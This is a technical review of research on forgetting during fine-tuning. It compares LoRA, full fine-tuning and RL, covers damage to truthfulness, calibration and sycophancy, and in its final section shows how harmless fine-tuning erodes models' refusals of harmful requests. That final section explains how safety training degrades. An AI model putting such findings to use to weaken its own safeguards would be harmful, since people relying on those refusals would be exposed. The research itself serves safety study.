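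In *Least but not Last*, Quercia, Bangun and colleagues (2026) tried starting the adapter from pieces in the middle of the list. They fine-tuned an image-recognition model on 11 new sets of pictures and measured how much accuracy it lost on the original set. When the adapter started about a third of the way down the list, the model lost an average of 2.6 points, compared with 6.5 for PiSSA, 7.1 for full fine-tuning and 8.8 for standard LoRA. All four methods averaged between 88.5% and 89.3% accuracy on the new pictures. Forgetting was higher at both ends of the list than in the middle, because training the weakest pieces also disturbed the strongest ones.

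The results for language are less clear. On mathematics, Llama 2 reached 43.0% when the adapter started three quarters of the way down, compared with 39.5% for PiSSA and 40.2% for MiLoRA at their recommended settings. Its outputs moved further from the original model's than with PiSSA, but less than with MiLoRA. The middle pieces could be trained at higher learning rates, at which some PiSSA and MiLoRA runs broke down, and this may explain much of the extra learning.

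Standard LoRA did better in a comparison that tuned the learning rate of each method separately. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics and code, and measured forgetting by the loss on Wikipedia text. LoRA forgot least in most settings. On code, PiSSA raised Llama's loss four times as much as LoRA did, although it scored 3.5 points higher on one of the two programming tests. The comparison included MiLoRA but not adapters that start from the middle, so the advantage that Quercia and colleagues found has not been tested with the same tuning.

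Li and colleagues also replaced groups of singular vectors in the trained models with the originals. For every method they tried, restoring the strongest group reduced forgetting more than restoring the middle or weakest group. This fits the evidence on intruders, since restoring the strongest vectors would remove any intruder among them. With LoRA, however, restoring the strongest group also lowered mathematics accuracy, by one point in Qwen but by 27 points in Llama, where much of the new skill evidently depended on those strong directions.

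*OPLoRA* (2025) tries to prevent this overlap by keeping the update perpendicular to the original matrix's strongest directions throughout training. In its experiments on Llama 2, updates that overlapped less with those directions caused less forgetting. Xie and Alanwar found that an update aligned with a matrix's strongest directions creates no intruders at any strength but can still distort what those directions do, so counting intruders would miss this kind of damage.

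## Reinforcement learning and supervised training: forgetting without a change in capacity

Limits on an update's rank, size or direction restrict how the weights may change. A developer can also leave the weights unrestricted and change what the model learns from. Supervised fine-tuning uses example answers, usually written by someone else, while reinforcement learning (RL) uses answers the model writes itself. Two studies from 2025 found that RL caused much less forgetting than supervised training, often while teaching the new task just as well.

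### Comparing the two methods at matched learning

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and software tool use, and trained a robot-control model with seven billion weights to pick up a can. For supervised training in mathematics and chemistry, they used larger models to produce worked answers and kept only the correct ones. For RL they used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which, like Thinking Machines Lab's method, compares each answer's reward with a group average. They based the reward only on success and added no penalty for distance from the original model.

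They measured forgetting in the language model on six tests covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. For the robot, they tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

They trained dozens of models to draw each method's frontier, kept those within two points of the best trade-off and fitted a curve through them. The listed settings allow 80 combinations for supervised training and ten for RL, so the search did not favour RL.

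With RL, scores on the earlier tests barely changed as the model improved at the new task. Supervised training reached similar accuracy only with large drops in those scores. The trade-off was worst in mathematics, where even small gains came with sharp losses. On chemistry, supervised training produced the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, so using a larger model did not prevent it.

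### Why a model's own answers keep it close

Shenfeld and colleagues base their explanation on KL divergence, which predicted forgetting well in their experiments. A task usually has many acceptable answers, and RL tends to find a solution close to what the model already does.

Suppose a model answers a question with "4" 30% of the time, "four" 10% of the time and something wrong the other 60%. RL samples from these answers and rewards both correct forms equally. If training removed the wrong answers and changed nothing else, the model would answer "4" 75% of the time and "four" 25%, which keeps the original three-to-one ratio.

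No other distribution that is always correct lies closer to the original. Write p for the original model's probabilities, p(S) for the total it gives to correct answers, and p(·|S) for its probabilities among the correct answers alone. For any distribution q that gives only correct answers,

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p(·|S)) − log p(S)

The last term is the same for every q. The first term is zero only when q keeps the original proportions, so keeping them gives the smallest divergence, which here is −log 0.4 ≈ 0.92. A teacher who always writes "four" is equally correct, but a model that imitates that teacher perfectly has a divergence of −log 0.1 ≈ 2.30.

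RL takes a small step toward the reweighted distribution, samples again from the updated model and repeats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions this process ends at the always-correct solution closest to the starting model. They concede that neural networks do not meet those conditions. Closeness in the proof is also measured by the divergence with the new model as the first argument, while the best predictor of forgetting has the original model first. In their digit experiment, the two directions predicted forgetting almost equally well.

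The formula also implies that if the model answers correctly only once in a thousand attempts, even the closest perfect solution has a divergence of about 6.9. RL should therefore preserve the most when the model can already do the task some of the time.

The digit experiment tested whether RL was necessary to limit forgetting. The network had to show whether a digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the same kind, so many sets of labels were equally correct. The researchers calculated the correct labels closest to the network's original outputs. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than RL, and supervised training on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL. At least in this small network, forgetting depended on which answers the model learned to give.

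*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes how supervised training on a teacher's answers can cause errors even when every example is correct. In the paper's theoretical classifier, each answer has several wordings, and the teacher prefers some of them. The classifier learns this preference along with the answer. Because it outputs the highest-scoring wording, a strongly favoured wording of the wrong answer can outscore every wording of the right one. A classifier that starts without such a preference does not develop one under RL that rewards all correct wordings equally.

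That result applies to a simple linear model and RL that averages over every possible answer instead of sampling a few. The gap disappears if the teacher has no preferred wording, and the errors shrink back to zero with enough further supervised training. The theory identifies one possible cause of forgetting, but it provides no way to estimate how much of the forgetting in language models comes from style.

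### Own answers or wrong answers

Unlike supervised training, RL trains the model on its own current answers and makes wrong answers less likely. To find out which difference matters, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions.

| Source of the answers | Learns from correct answers only | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model as it trains | 1-0 Reinforce | GRPO |
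| Outside sources | Ordinary supervised training | SimPO |

1-0 Reinforce samples answers from the current model and trains only on the correct ones. SimPO trains the model to prefer a supplied correct answer to an incorrect one from another model.

1-0 Reinforce behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO behaved much like supervised training. At the same accuracy, GRPO and 1-0 Reinforce, which trained on the model's own answers, forgot less and stayed closer to the original model in KL divergence. This is good evidence against the idea that learning from mistakes protects the model from forgetting, though it comes from one task.

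### Four more models

*Retaining by Doing* reached the same conclusion with four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion weights. The researchers trained each on instruction following, general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They then measured the average loss in performance on the other two tasks, a mathematics test, and two safety datasets. The table gives the gain on the new task and the loss elsewhere, in percentage points, for the two larger models. A negative loss is a slight improvement.

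| Model | New task | Supervised: gain / loss | GRPO: gain / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction following | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Instruction following | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
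| Qwen2.5-7B | Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Supervised training taught the models more than RL only on instruction following and, by one point, on general knowledge in Qwen. In the other three cases, the RL-trained models learned more and forgot less, so a difference in learning can't explain why they forgot less. The averages don't show how much of the forgetting came from the safety datasets.

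Lowering the learning rate in supervised training reduced forgetting, but the model then learned the new task less well, even after ten epochs instead of two.

The KL penalty that many RL methods include was not responsible either, since removing it left the trade-off about the same, except in Llama models trained on instruction following. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler RL method that does not compare each answer with a group average, also forgot little. On Countdown, however, REINFORCE raised Llama's score by only 7.5 points, so the model had less opportunity to forget.

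Training on correct answers written by the original model did not prevent forgetting. The researchers sampled five answers per question before training and used the correct ones for supervised training. After training on general knowledge this way, Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 for GRPO. Its divergence from the original model was 39.3, compared with 4.1 for GRPO. In theory, the original model's correct answers are the closest possible target to the original model, but a few fixed samples represent that target poorly, and the model can overfit to them.

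Generating new answers at the start of each epoch worked much better. Accuracy roughly matched or exceeded that of ordinary supervised training, with little or no forgetting. This method also takes less compute than RL, which needs new answers at every step.

### When supervised training can forget less

*Retaining by Doing* also describes a case in which RL causes more forgetting than supervised training. Supervised training pushes a model to cover every answer the teacher might give, while RL lets it concentrate on some of the good ones, so one might expect a model trained with RL to lose old behaviour more readily.

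A simulation with bell curves confirmed this for a model with a single peak. The peak began over the old behaviour, and training pulled it toward a new one. By the time the model had gained 0.9 of the new behaviour (on a scale from 0 to 1), it had lost 0.64 of the old behaviour under supervised training and 0.70 under RL. A model with one peak can reach the new behaviour only by moving or stretching that peak away from the old one.

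The result reversed when the model began with two peaks, one over the old behaviour and one nearer the new. RL moved the second peak and barely changed the first, while supervised training took probability from the first and lost 0.12 of the old behaviour. A language model that already handles many kinds of request is probably closer to this case. But when the researchers placed the new behaviour further away, RL began to cause forgetting too.

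In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found substantial forgetting when they used RL to train models on a sequence of five recent image-and-text tasks, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. They argue that earlier studies used tasks too familiar or too similar to reveal the problem.

### Where KL divergence misleads

Luo and colleagues also explain when divergence on the new task should fail as a predictor. Forgetting depends on how the model's behaviour changes on *old* tasks, and they prove that

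loss of average reward on an old task ≤ B√(H·KL/2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and KL is the average divergence per token on the old task. Divergence on the new task can stand in for this only if the two tasks are similar enough. The bound itself is loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 1,000 tokens, a divergence of 0.01 per token allows a loss of 2.2, which is more than the whole range.

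In *Retaining by Doing*, low divergence distinguished RL from supervised training, but divergence was less reliable for ranking the supervised methods by how much they forgot. Llama-3.2-1B lost 28.9 points on general knowledge when it trained on a larger model's answers and 34.6 when it trained on answers it had generated before fine-tuning, even though its divergence was higher with the larger model's answers.

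In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report that an RL model kept more of its earlier ability than a supervised model did, even though it diverged more. This is a weak counterexample because the RL run started from the supervised model and they measured divergence on the retention tests.

### Weight changes and the missing LoRA comparison

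Shenfeld and colleagues found evidence against some researchers' suggestion that RL forgets less because it changes only a small share of the weights. The updates were sparse because the number format used in training rounded many small changes to zero. With a more precise format, the updates were no longer sparse, and the models performed identically. Rank could not explain the difference in forgetting either, because every update was full-rank.

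These results show that training can preserve earlier behaviour without a low-rank restriction, but they don't show what such a restriction would add. Measuring that would require training the same model with supervised training and with RL, each with LoRA and with every weight free, and comparing forgetting across the four runs. The settings listed by Shenfeld and colleagues and in *Retaining by Doing* include no LoRA runs. The experiments in which rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning in RL measured only learning, not forgetting. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) used LoRA and RL together in all its robot control experiments, so its results alone can't show which of the two protects the model.

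Developers can also limit divergence from the original model directly. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) added a KL penalty to supervised training of small adapters and found settings that greatly reduced forgetting while the model still learned the new task. Supervised training leaves more divergence for a penalty to correct than RL does, because RL already tends to keep the model close to the original.

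### Preparing a model for later fine-tuning

All these methods depend on the person doing the fine-tuning. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, instead change the earlier stage, in which the developer teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Their method, FRPO, looks for a model π whose behaviour would remain good after any later change within a KL limit ρ:

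maximize over π the minimum over Q of Q's average reward, subject to KL(Q ‖ π) ≤ ρ

Here Q is any model that later fine-tuning might produce. The worst Q shifts probability toward bad answers that π already gives occasionally. Preparing for it amounts to maximizing

−λ log E[exp(−r/λ)]

where r is the reward for an answer, E is the average over the model's answers, and λ sets how heavily bad answers count. Suppose one model always earns 0.8, while another earns 1 on 90% of its answers and 0 on the rest. Ordinary RL prefers the second, whose average is 0.9. With λ at 0.2, the second scores only about 0.45 and FRPO prefers the first.

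Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, using either GRPO or FRPO. They then fine-tuned every weight on general instructions or school mathematics. Afterwards, the FRPO models refused more harmful requests than the GRPO models. Learning less from the fine-tuning does not explain this difference, since the FRPO version of Mistral scored 56.2% on the mathematics test and the GRPO version scored 55.5%.

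FRPO's advantage held across 48 further settings, some with LoRA and some without. Most of these settings stayed below a divergence of 0.3 per token, beyond which the models stopped giving helpful answers. FRPO also preserved safety better than a method that prepares a model for small changes to its *weights*. All of this fine-tuning used ordinary data, so the results do not show how well FRPO would preserve safety if someone deliberately trained a model to comply with harmful requests.

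A second experiment shows that a low rank can offer little protection. The researchers trained a model on mathematics with each method, reaching 73.0% on a standard test, and then fine-tuned it on code with rank-16 LoRA. On the mathematics test, the GRPO model fell to 42.3% and the best FRPO model to 64.5%, while their programming scores were almost identical. The adapters had the same rank, so the 22-point difference came from the earlier mathematics training.

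RL did not protect refusals when the reward favoured helpfulness. Sabbaghi and colleagues used GRPO to make the safety-trained models more helpful, and all of them became less safe. Their answers grew longer, and their answers to harmful requests also became more detailed. Models trained with a smaller λ kept more of their safety but gained slightly less helpfulness.

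## Teaching a model new facts: what happens to truthfulness and calibration

Teaching a model new facts is especially likely to harm its truthfulness and calibration (how well its confidence matches its accuracy), because the model is trained to give confident answers on subjects that are new to it. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, by Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, compares LoRA and full fine-tuning in this setting. LoRA preserved general abilities somewhat better than full fine-tuning, but was no better at preserving truthfulness or calibration.

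### Facts about invented authors

The study trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B for up to five epochs on 90% of TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. The test had 400 reworded questions, each with one correct answer and several altered ones. The original models chose the correct answer about 53% of the time, which is the baseline for measuring learning.

The table shows accuracy on these questions, in percent, and the average change, in points, on four older tests. Three (HellaSwag, WinoGrande and MMLU) are multiple-choice. The fourth, IFEval, requires written answers that follow instructions a program can check, such as a word limit.

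| Method | Qwen: new facts | Qwen: older tests | Llama: new facts | Llama: older tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.5 | – | 52.8 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| Full fine-tuning, small learning rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| Full fine-tuning, penalty on distance from the original weights | 83.5 | −5.4 | 82.8 | −6.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | 82.0 | −5.3 |
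| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |

LoRA learned almost as much as full fine-tuning, and its scores on the older tests fell two to four points less. The distance penalty, which leaves every weight free to change, did better than LoRA on Qwen and slightly worse on Llama. FINCH, the researchers' own method, also trains every weight but adjusts the learning rate according to the current loss, and it prevented nearly all the forgetting.

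A small fixed learning rate was much less effective here than on mathematics, where it let full fine-tuning beat LoRA. The researchers chose the largest rate that kept average forgetting below two points, and at that rate Qwen gained only 12 points on the new facts instead of 30.

Part of the measured forgetting is a change of style. After ordinary full fine-tuning on the short TOFU answers, the average length of Qwen's IFEval responses fell from 1,721 characters to 572, which makes instructions about length and format harder to satisfy.

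The learning-rate search may have put LoRA at a disadvantage. It tried only four rates for LoRA, each ten times the last (from 0.0002 to 0.2), but six rates for full fine-tuning, spaced more closely. The researchers kept the checkpoint that scored best on the new facts, regardless of how much earlier knowledge was lost. They also don't report the adapters' rank, so we can't tell from this result how truthfulness varies with capacity.

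### Three tests related to honesty

Prashant and colleagues gave the Qwen models three further tests. In TruthfulQA, the model gets questions that invite a popular misconception, such as whether cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, and has to prefer the true answer to the false ones. In HaluEval, the model gets a question with one correct and one made-up answer, and has to identify the made-up one.

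The third test measures calibration, which means how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The model answers TruthfulQA questions and gives its confidence from 0 to 100. The Brier score is then the average of

(p − y)²

where p is the stated confidence as a fraction, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A confident mistake costs the most, so a lower score is better.

The researchers ran the same tests after training Qwen on university chemistry questions and on instructions in Galician, a language it was weak in. The table shows changes from the original model in points, with the Brier score multiplied by 100. The new-task score is accuracy for the author and chemistry tasks. For Galician, it is how often a judge model rated the fine-tuned model's language better than the original's, adjusted for ties.

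| Training data | Method | New task | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | Brier (a rise is worse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authors | Full fine-tuning | 83.5 | −13.9 | −9.8 | +14.7 |
| Invented authors | LoRA | 82.3 | −16.4 | −4.3 | +14.9 |
| Invented authors | FINCH | 83.3 | −2.6 | +3.3 | +9.1 |
| Chemistry | Full fine-tuning | 62.5 | −5.9 | −15.3 | +1.4 |
| Chemistry | LoRA | 51.7 | −0.6 | −1.6 | +5.2 |
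| Chemistry | FINCH | 65.0 | +0.2 | −0.6 | +2.6 |
| Galician | Full fine-tuning | 89.0 | −7.8 | −18.8 | +6.2 |
| Galician | LoRA | 90.5 | −10.7 | −8.2 | +12.7 |
| Galician | FINCH | 90.0 | −4.0 | +6.7 | +3.3 |

After training on the invented authors, LoRA scored slightly worse than full fine-tuning on TruthfulQA, better on HaluEval, and the same on calibration. The TruthfulQA gap of 2.5 points is about 20 of the test's 817 questions, and the results have no margins of error, so they don't establish that LoRA harms truthfulness more. But LoRA clearly did not prevent the damage, which was large with both methods.

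The Galician results show the same pattern, with worse calibration under LoRA. They deserve a little less weight because a third method in the same table has exactly the same three honesty results as full fine-tuning, which may be a copying error. In chemistry, LoRA preserved truthfulness much better than full fine-tuning but learned 11 points less, so the comparison is not between models that learned equal amounts.

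None of these tests fully measures honesty. A model can score lower on TruthfulQA because it has lost knowledge, without becoming less honest. A model that identifies made-up answers on HaluEval may still produce them itself. The Brier score comes closest, but it also rises when accuracy falls. If a model's stated confidence were always 80%, a 16-point drop in accuracy would by itself raise its Brier score by nearly 10 points. None of the tests rewarded declining to answer.

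### The bound behind FINCH

FINCH lowers the learning rate when the loss is high and raises it as the loss falls. The argument for this starts from the size of the training signal, which for each token depends on the gap between the probabilities the model gives and the ones it should give. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits this gap to the square root of twice the loss, so the signal is at most a constant times √L, where L is the loss on the current batch.

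One training step moves the weights by the learning rate η times this signal. If the network is reasonably smooth, a small movement of the weights can change the log-probability of any older text by at most a constant times the distance moved. Putting the two limits together gives

forgetting in one step ≤ C₁η√L + C₂η²L

where forgetting is the rise in loss on older data, and C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the network. When η is small, only the first term matters. Setting

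η = κ/√L

then keeps the limit at about C₁κ for every step, where κ is a constant that the developer chooses. If the loss falls from 4 to 0.25, for example, the learning rate rises fourfold. In practice, FINCH uses a running average of recent losses and caps the rate at 0.00005. An ordinary schedule does nearly the reverse: after a short warm-up it takes its largest steps early, when unfamiliar facts still produce a high loss.

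The bound makes FINCH plausible but doesn't explain how well it works. It is an upper limit that may be far above the actual forgetting, and it ignores the direction of the update, which matters a great deal. The proof also assumes plain SGD, while the experiments used AdamW, which rescales the training signal, weakening the link between the loss and the length of a step. In ordinary full fine-tuning, reducing the maximum size of the signal a hundredfold cut Qwen's average drop on the older tests only from 9.6 to 8.3 points.

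The experimental evidence is stronger. Over three tasks and two models, the average changes on the older tests summed to a loss of 61.9 points with ordinary full fine-tuning and 3.9 points with FINCH. However, training on the invented authors worsened calibration even with FINCH, raising the Brier score by 9.1 points.

### Why new facts displace old ones

A more controlled experiment directly measured how many known facts a model loses as it learns new ones. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on facts such as which country a place is in, 8,000 that it already knew and 8,000 that it did not. They counted a fact as known only if the model answered correctly with each of 20 different prompts. They then tested the model on known facts that were not in the training data.

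Accuracy on those facts peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the drop was caused by the new facts rather than by fine-tuning itself. Accuracy fell further on facts the model had known less securely, from about 64% to 43%.

The table compares several restrictions at nearly equal learning, in percent.

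| Method | New facts learned | Old facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | about 95 | 81.4 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8 | 83.4 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94.8 | 82.6 |
| Self-distillation | 93.4 | 90.8 |

LoRA had a modest advantage over full fine-tuning. The larger adapter kept more than the smaller one, the opposite of what one would expect if low rank caused this advantage. All the methods used the same learning rate, which is low for LoRA, so smaller effective steps may account for some of its advantage.

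Self-distillation preserved far more of the model's knowledge. It first trains the model for one epoch on known facts and saves a copy, then trains on the full data with a KL penalty for diverging from the copy's output probabilities. Every weight can still change, but the penalty limits how far the model's answers drift. The method also helped when training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, where final accuracy on known facts was 85.2%, compared with 79.5% for ordinary training.

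With only its attention layers trained, the model kept 93.1% of the old facts but learned just 1% of the new ones. This restriction is useful for teaching a format without new facts, but it doesn't solve the problem of learning facts safely.

To find out why new facts damage what a model already knows, Kaplan and colleagues trained a model on invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes. The model learned both kinds perfectly. With 10,000 new facts, its score on real places fell by 10.3 points for the realistic names and 2.1 for the codes. With a million, it fell by 39 points for the realistic names and at most 4 for the codes. This suggests that the model wasn't simply running out of capacity, since the codes should then have done similar damage.

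The researchers explain this by treating the model as a memory that links a pattern k for each name to an answer. In their simplified account, learning a new fact changes the score of an answer to an old question by

η × (effect on that answer) × (k_new · k_old)

The last term measures how similarly the model represents the two names. Teaching it that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also shifts its output for Milan toward Greece, while teaching it the same fact about a random code barely affects Milan. Each new fact changes the memory by a rank-one update, so even limiting updates to rank one would not prevent them from altering the outputs for similar names.

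### Losing the habit of saying "I don't know"

A very small adapter can stop a model from admitting when it doesn't know something. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) used rank-1 LoRA to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between 1 and 3,000 new facts. The adapter could learn 98% of the 3,000 facts.

Before training, the model declined to answer 3,189 of about 21,000 questions, with phrases such as "I cannot verify". After training on one new fact, it declined 758, and after ten, it declined none. It guessed instead, often giving the same answer. One version trained on ten facts answered with the town of Alençon 9,393 times over repeated runs of the test. Scores on TruthfulQA also fell as the number of new facts grew.

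Every training example paired a question with an answer, so nothing in the training encouraged the model to keep declining. Training ran for ten epochs at a high learning rate (0.001), and a lower rate or fewer epochs might have done less harm. The experiment did not include full fine-tuning, so it shows that rank 1 fails to protect this trait but not whether rank 1 preserves more of it than full fine-tuning would.

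After fine-tuning, the model may still represent the difference between questions it can and can't answer. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) divide honesty into recognizing the limits of one's knowledge and expressing that recognition. They argue that fine-tuning mainly damages the expression.

One study fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Afterwards, the model often answered questions with false premises as though they made sense. Yet simple classifiers, called probes, could distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions well using only the model's internal signals. Probes trained on the original model also worked well when applied unchanged to the fine-tuned one. Honest behaviour recovered substantially after only 60 training steps on examples of admitting ignorance.

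The transfer of the probes is good evidence that the relevant information survived. It doesn't show that the model would use that information to judge its own knowledge, since a probe might respond to odd wording in a false-premise question. The result also doesn't conflict with the loss of facts that Kaplan and colleagues measured, because a model could give wrong answers about real cities and still recognize a nonsensical question.

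### Restoring selected neurons

Shi and colleagues use this finding to repair models after fine-tuning. Their method, honesty-critical neurons restoration (HCNR), scores each neuron by how strongly it affects the loss on 128 honesty examples and on 128 examples of the new task. If these scores are h and t, the neuron's priority is

h × log(h/t)

which favours neurons that matter a lot for honesty and little for the task. HCNR selects the top half of the neurons in each layer, but only in the 40% of layers where fine-tuning changed them most. It resets their weights to the original values, about 20% of the model's total, and then adjusts them slightly so that they work with the neurons that kept their new values.

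The researchers measured honesty on five sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions the model declined with the share of its refusals that were justified. The refusal gap is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones. The table gives averages for the model trained on HotpotQA, in percent or percentage points.

| Model | F1 | Refusal gap | HotpotQA accuracy |
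|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 52.0 | 31.1 | 30.7 |
| Further training on admitting ignorance | 70.6 | 33.4 | 27.1 |
| HCNR | 72.8 | 42.6 | 30.3 |

HCNR improved both honesty measures with almost no loss of performance on the new task, and took about four minutes. After fine-tuning on medical questions, it raised F1 from 57.2 to 73.0 and the refusal gap from 34.6 to 46.2. The researchers report that it recovered 33.25% of the lost honesty overall, which would leave most of it unrecovered.

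The refusal gap is more informative than F1, because a model that refuses every question gets an F1 of 67% when half of them are unanswerable. On false-premise questions, HCNR raised F1 from 56.5 to 68.3 but narrowed the refusal gap from 23.3 to 17.6, so the repaired model refused more without getting better at telling which questions to refuse. The choice of neurons also matters less than the method's name implies. Resetting random neurons and applying the same adjustment achieved a large part of the full improvement, with an average F1 of 65.4 and a gap of 36.3.

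### Calibration and sycophancy at different ranks

There is very little controlled evidence on how rank affects honesty. Apart from the experiments on new facts, most of it comes from calibration tests on small classifiers. No study appears to vary the rank and measure how often a chat model admits ignorance.

In one of these tests, calibration was much worse with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy among predictions of similar confidence. The error was 0.018 with full fine-tuning, 0.149 with LoRA at rank 16 and 0.152 with LoRA at rank 4. Average confidence was 76% to 80% with LoRA and 96% with full fine-tuning, which suggests the LoRA models were underconfident.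 This was a single run on one dataset.

In *HypeLoRA* (2026), a larger version of RoBERTa was better calibrated with LoRA than with full fine-tuning on two language tasks, and worse on two others. These classifiers choose among a few fixed labels, and their confidence is a calculated probability, so the results may not apply to a chat model that states its confidence in words.

The evidence is weaker still for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training for warmth also made models more sycophantic. It used rank-8 LoRA on four open models and full fine-tuning on GPT-4o, so the problem can occur with either method, but the models differ too much to compare the methods.

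In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models to agree with users' mistaken beliefs about law. The models became sycophantic about finance, security and sport at almost the same rate as about law. This held across many training settings. It made little difference whether training changed only the first three layers or only the last three, so limiting where the weights could change did not confine the sycophancy to law.

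## Harmless fine-tuning and the loss of refusals

A model trained to refuse harmful requests may start to comply with them after further training on ordinary material such as school mathematics or everyday instructions. Filtering out harmful training examples doesn't solve this, because the ordinary material contains none. Models trained with LoRA often keep most of their refusals, but there is little evidence that the adapter's small size is the reason. In the one direct comparison of safety scores below, full fine-tuning with better settings did almost as well as LoRA.

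### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that full fine-tuning on harmless data made chat models less safe, and that some parameter-efficient methods could reduce safety even more.

One explanation is that refusals depend heavily on the first few words of a response. A model that begins with "I can't help" usually goes on to refuse, and one that begins with "Sure" usually answers. The responses in fine-tuning examples nearly always begin with an answer, so training on them makes such openings more likely, perhaps for harmful requests too.

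Fine-tuning may also make the model more willing to comply in general. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Offset Learning* that harmful and harmless training data can weaken refusals in the same way, by teaching the model to shift from refusing to complying. In their experiments, a shift learned only from harmless requests carried over to harmful ones.

Another explanation is that refusals survive only small changes to the weights. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, added random noise to a model's weights and found that it stopped refusing while its general usefulness had dropped only slightly. Researchers use the term "safety basin" for the region around the original weights where a model stays safe.

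Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked how models leave this region. They trained models on harmful answers and treated the resulting change in the weights as a "danger direction". Then they trained the original models on harmless instructions, using rank-8 LoRA, and measured

p(t) = (θₜ − θ₀) · v

where θ₀ is the original set of weights, θₜ is the set after t steps, and v is the danger direction scaled to length 1. The result is how far the model has moved in that direction.

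Training Qwen3-8B on 5,000 everyday instructions quickly raised p, the measure of drift toward danger, to about 6, while the model's safety score fell only from 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the safety score fell below 1. Safety fell as drift increased in all three models tested, though the late drop was less pronounced in one. A safety test partway through training could therefore miss most of the damage.

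The danger direction may partly reflect learning to answer questions, whatever their content. It came from supervised training on example answers, the same method used for the harmless data, so one would expect some overlap. Still, moving the original models' weights in this direction did make them less safe.

The choice of fine-tuning data also matters. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory in which the loss of safety depends partly on how similar the new data is to the data used for safety training. Kim and colleagues found large differences between harmless datasets. After full fine-tuning on Dolly and Alpaca, two common instruction sets, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave unsafe responses to 16% and 18% of harmful requests. After training on 50,000 examples from a third set, Orca, it did so for only 0.2%,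 and it scored slightly higher on a test of general usefulness.

A model that stops refusing may still retain what it learned in safety training. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that the shape of a model's loss on harmful content stays much the same after fine-tuning, whichever method the developer uses, and suggests that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour without erasing it. This would resemble the evidence on honesty, where models stopped admitting ignorance but still represented which questions they could answer.

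### Adapters and soft prompts

Taraghi and colleagues made the broadest comparison of restricted methods. They used LoRA, IA3, prompt tuning and P-tuning to train Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B on about 20,800 harmless conversations. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories such as fraud, malware and privacy violations. They classified the responses with Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect unsafe content, and the safety score is the percentage classified as safe.

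Before fine-tuning, Llama scored 94%, Gemma 92% and Qwen 84%, while Mistral, which had received no safety training, scored 55%. The researchers therefore measured changes from each model's starting score.

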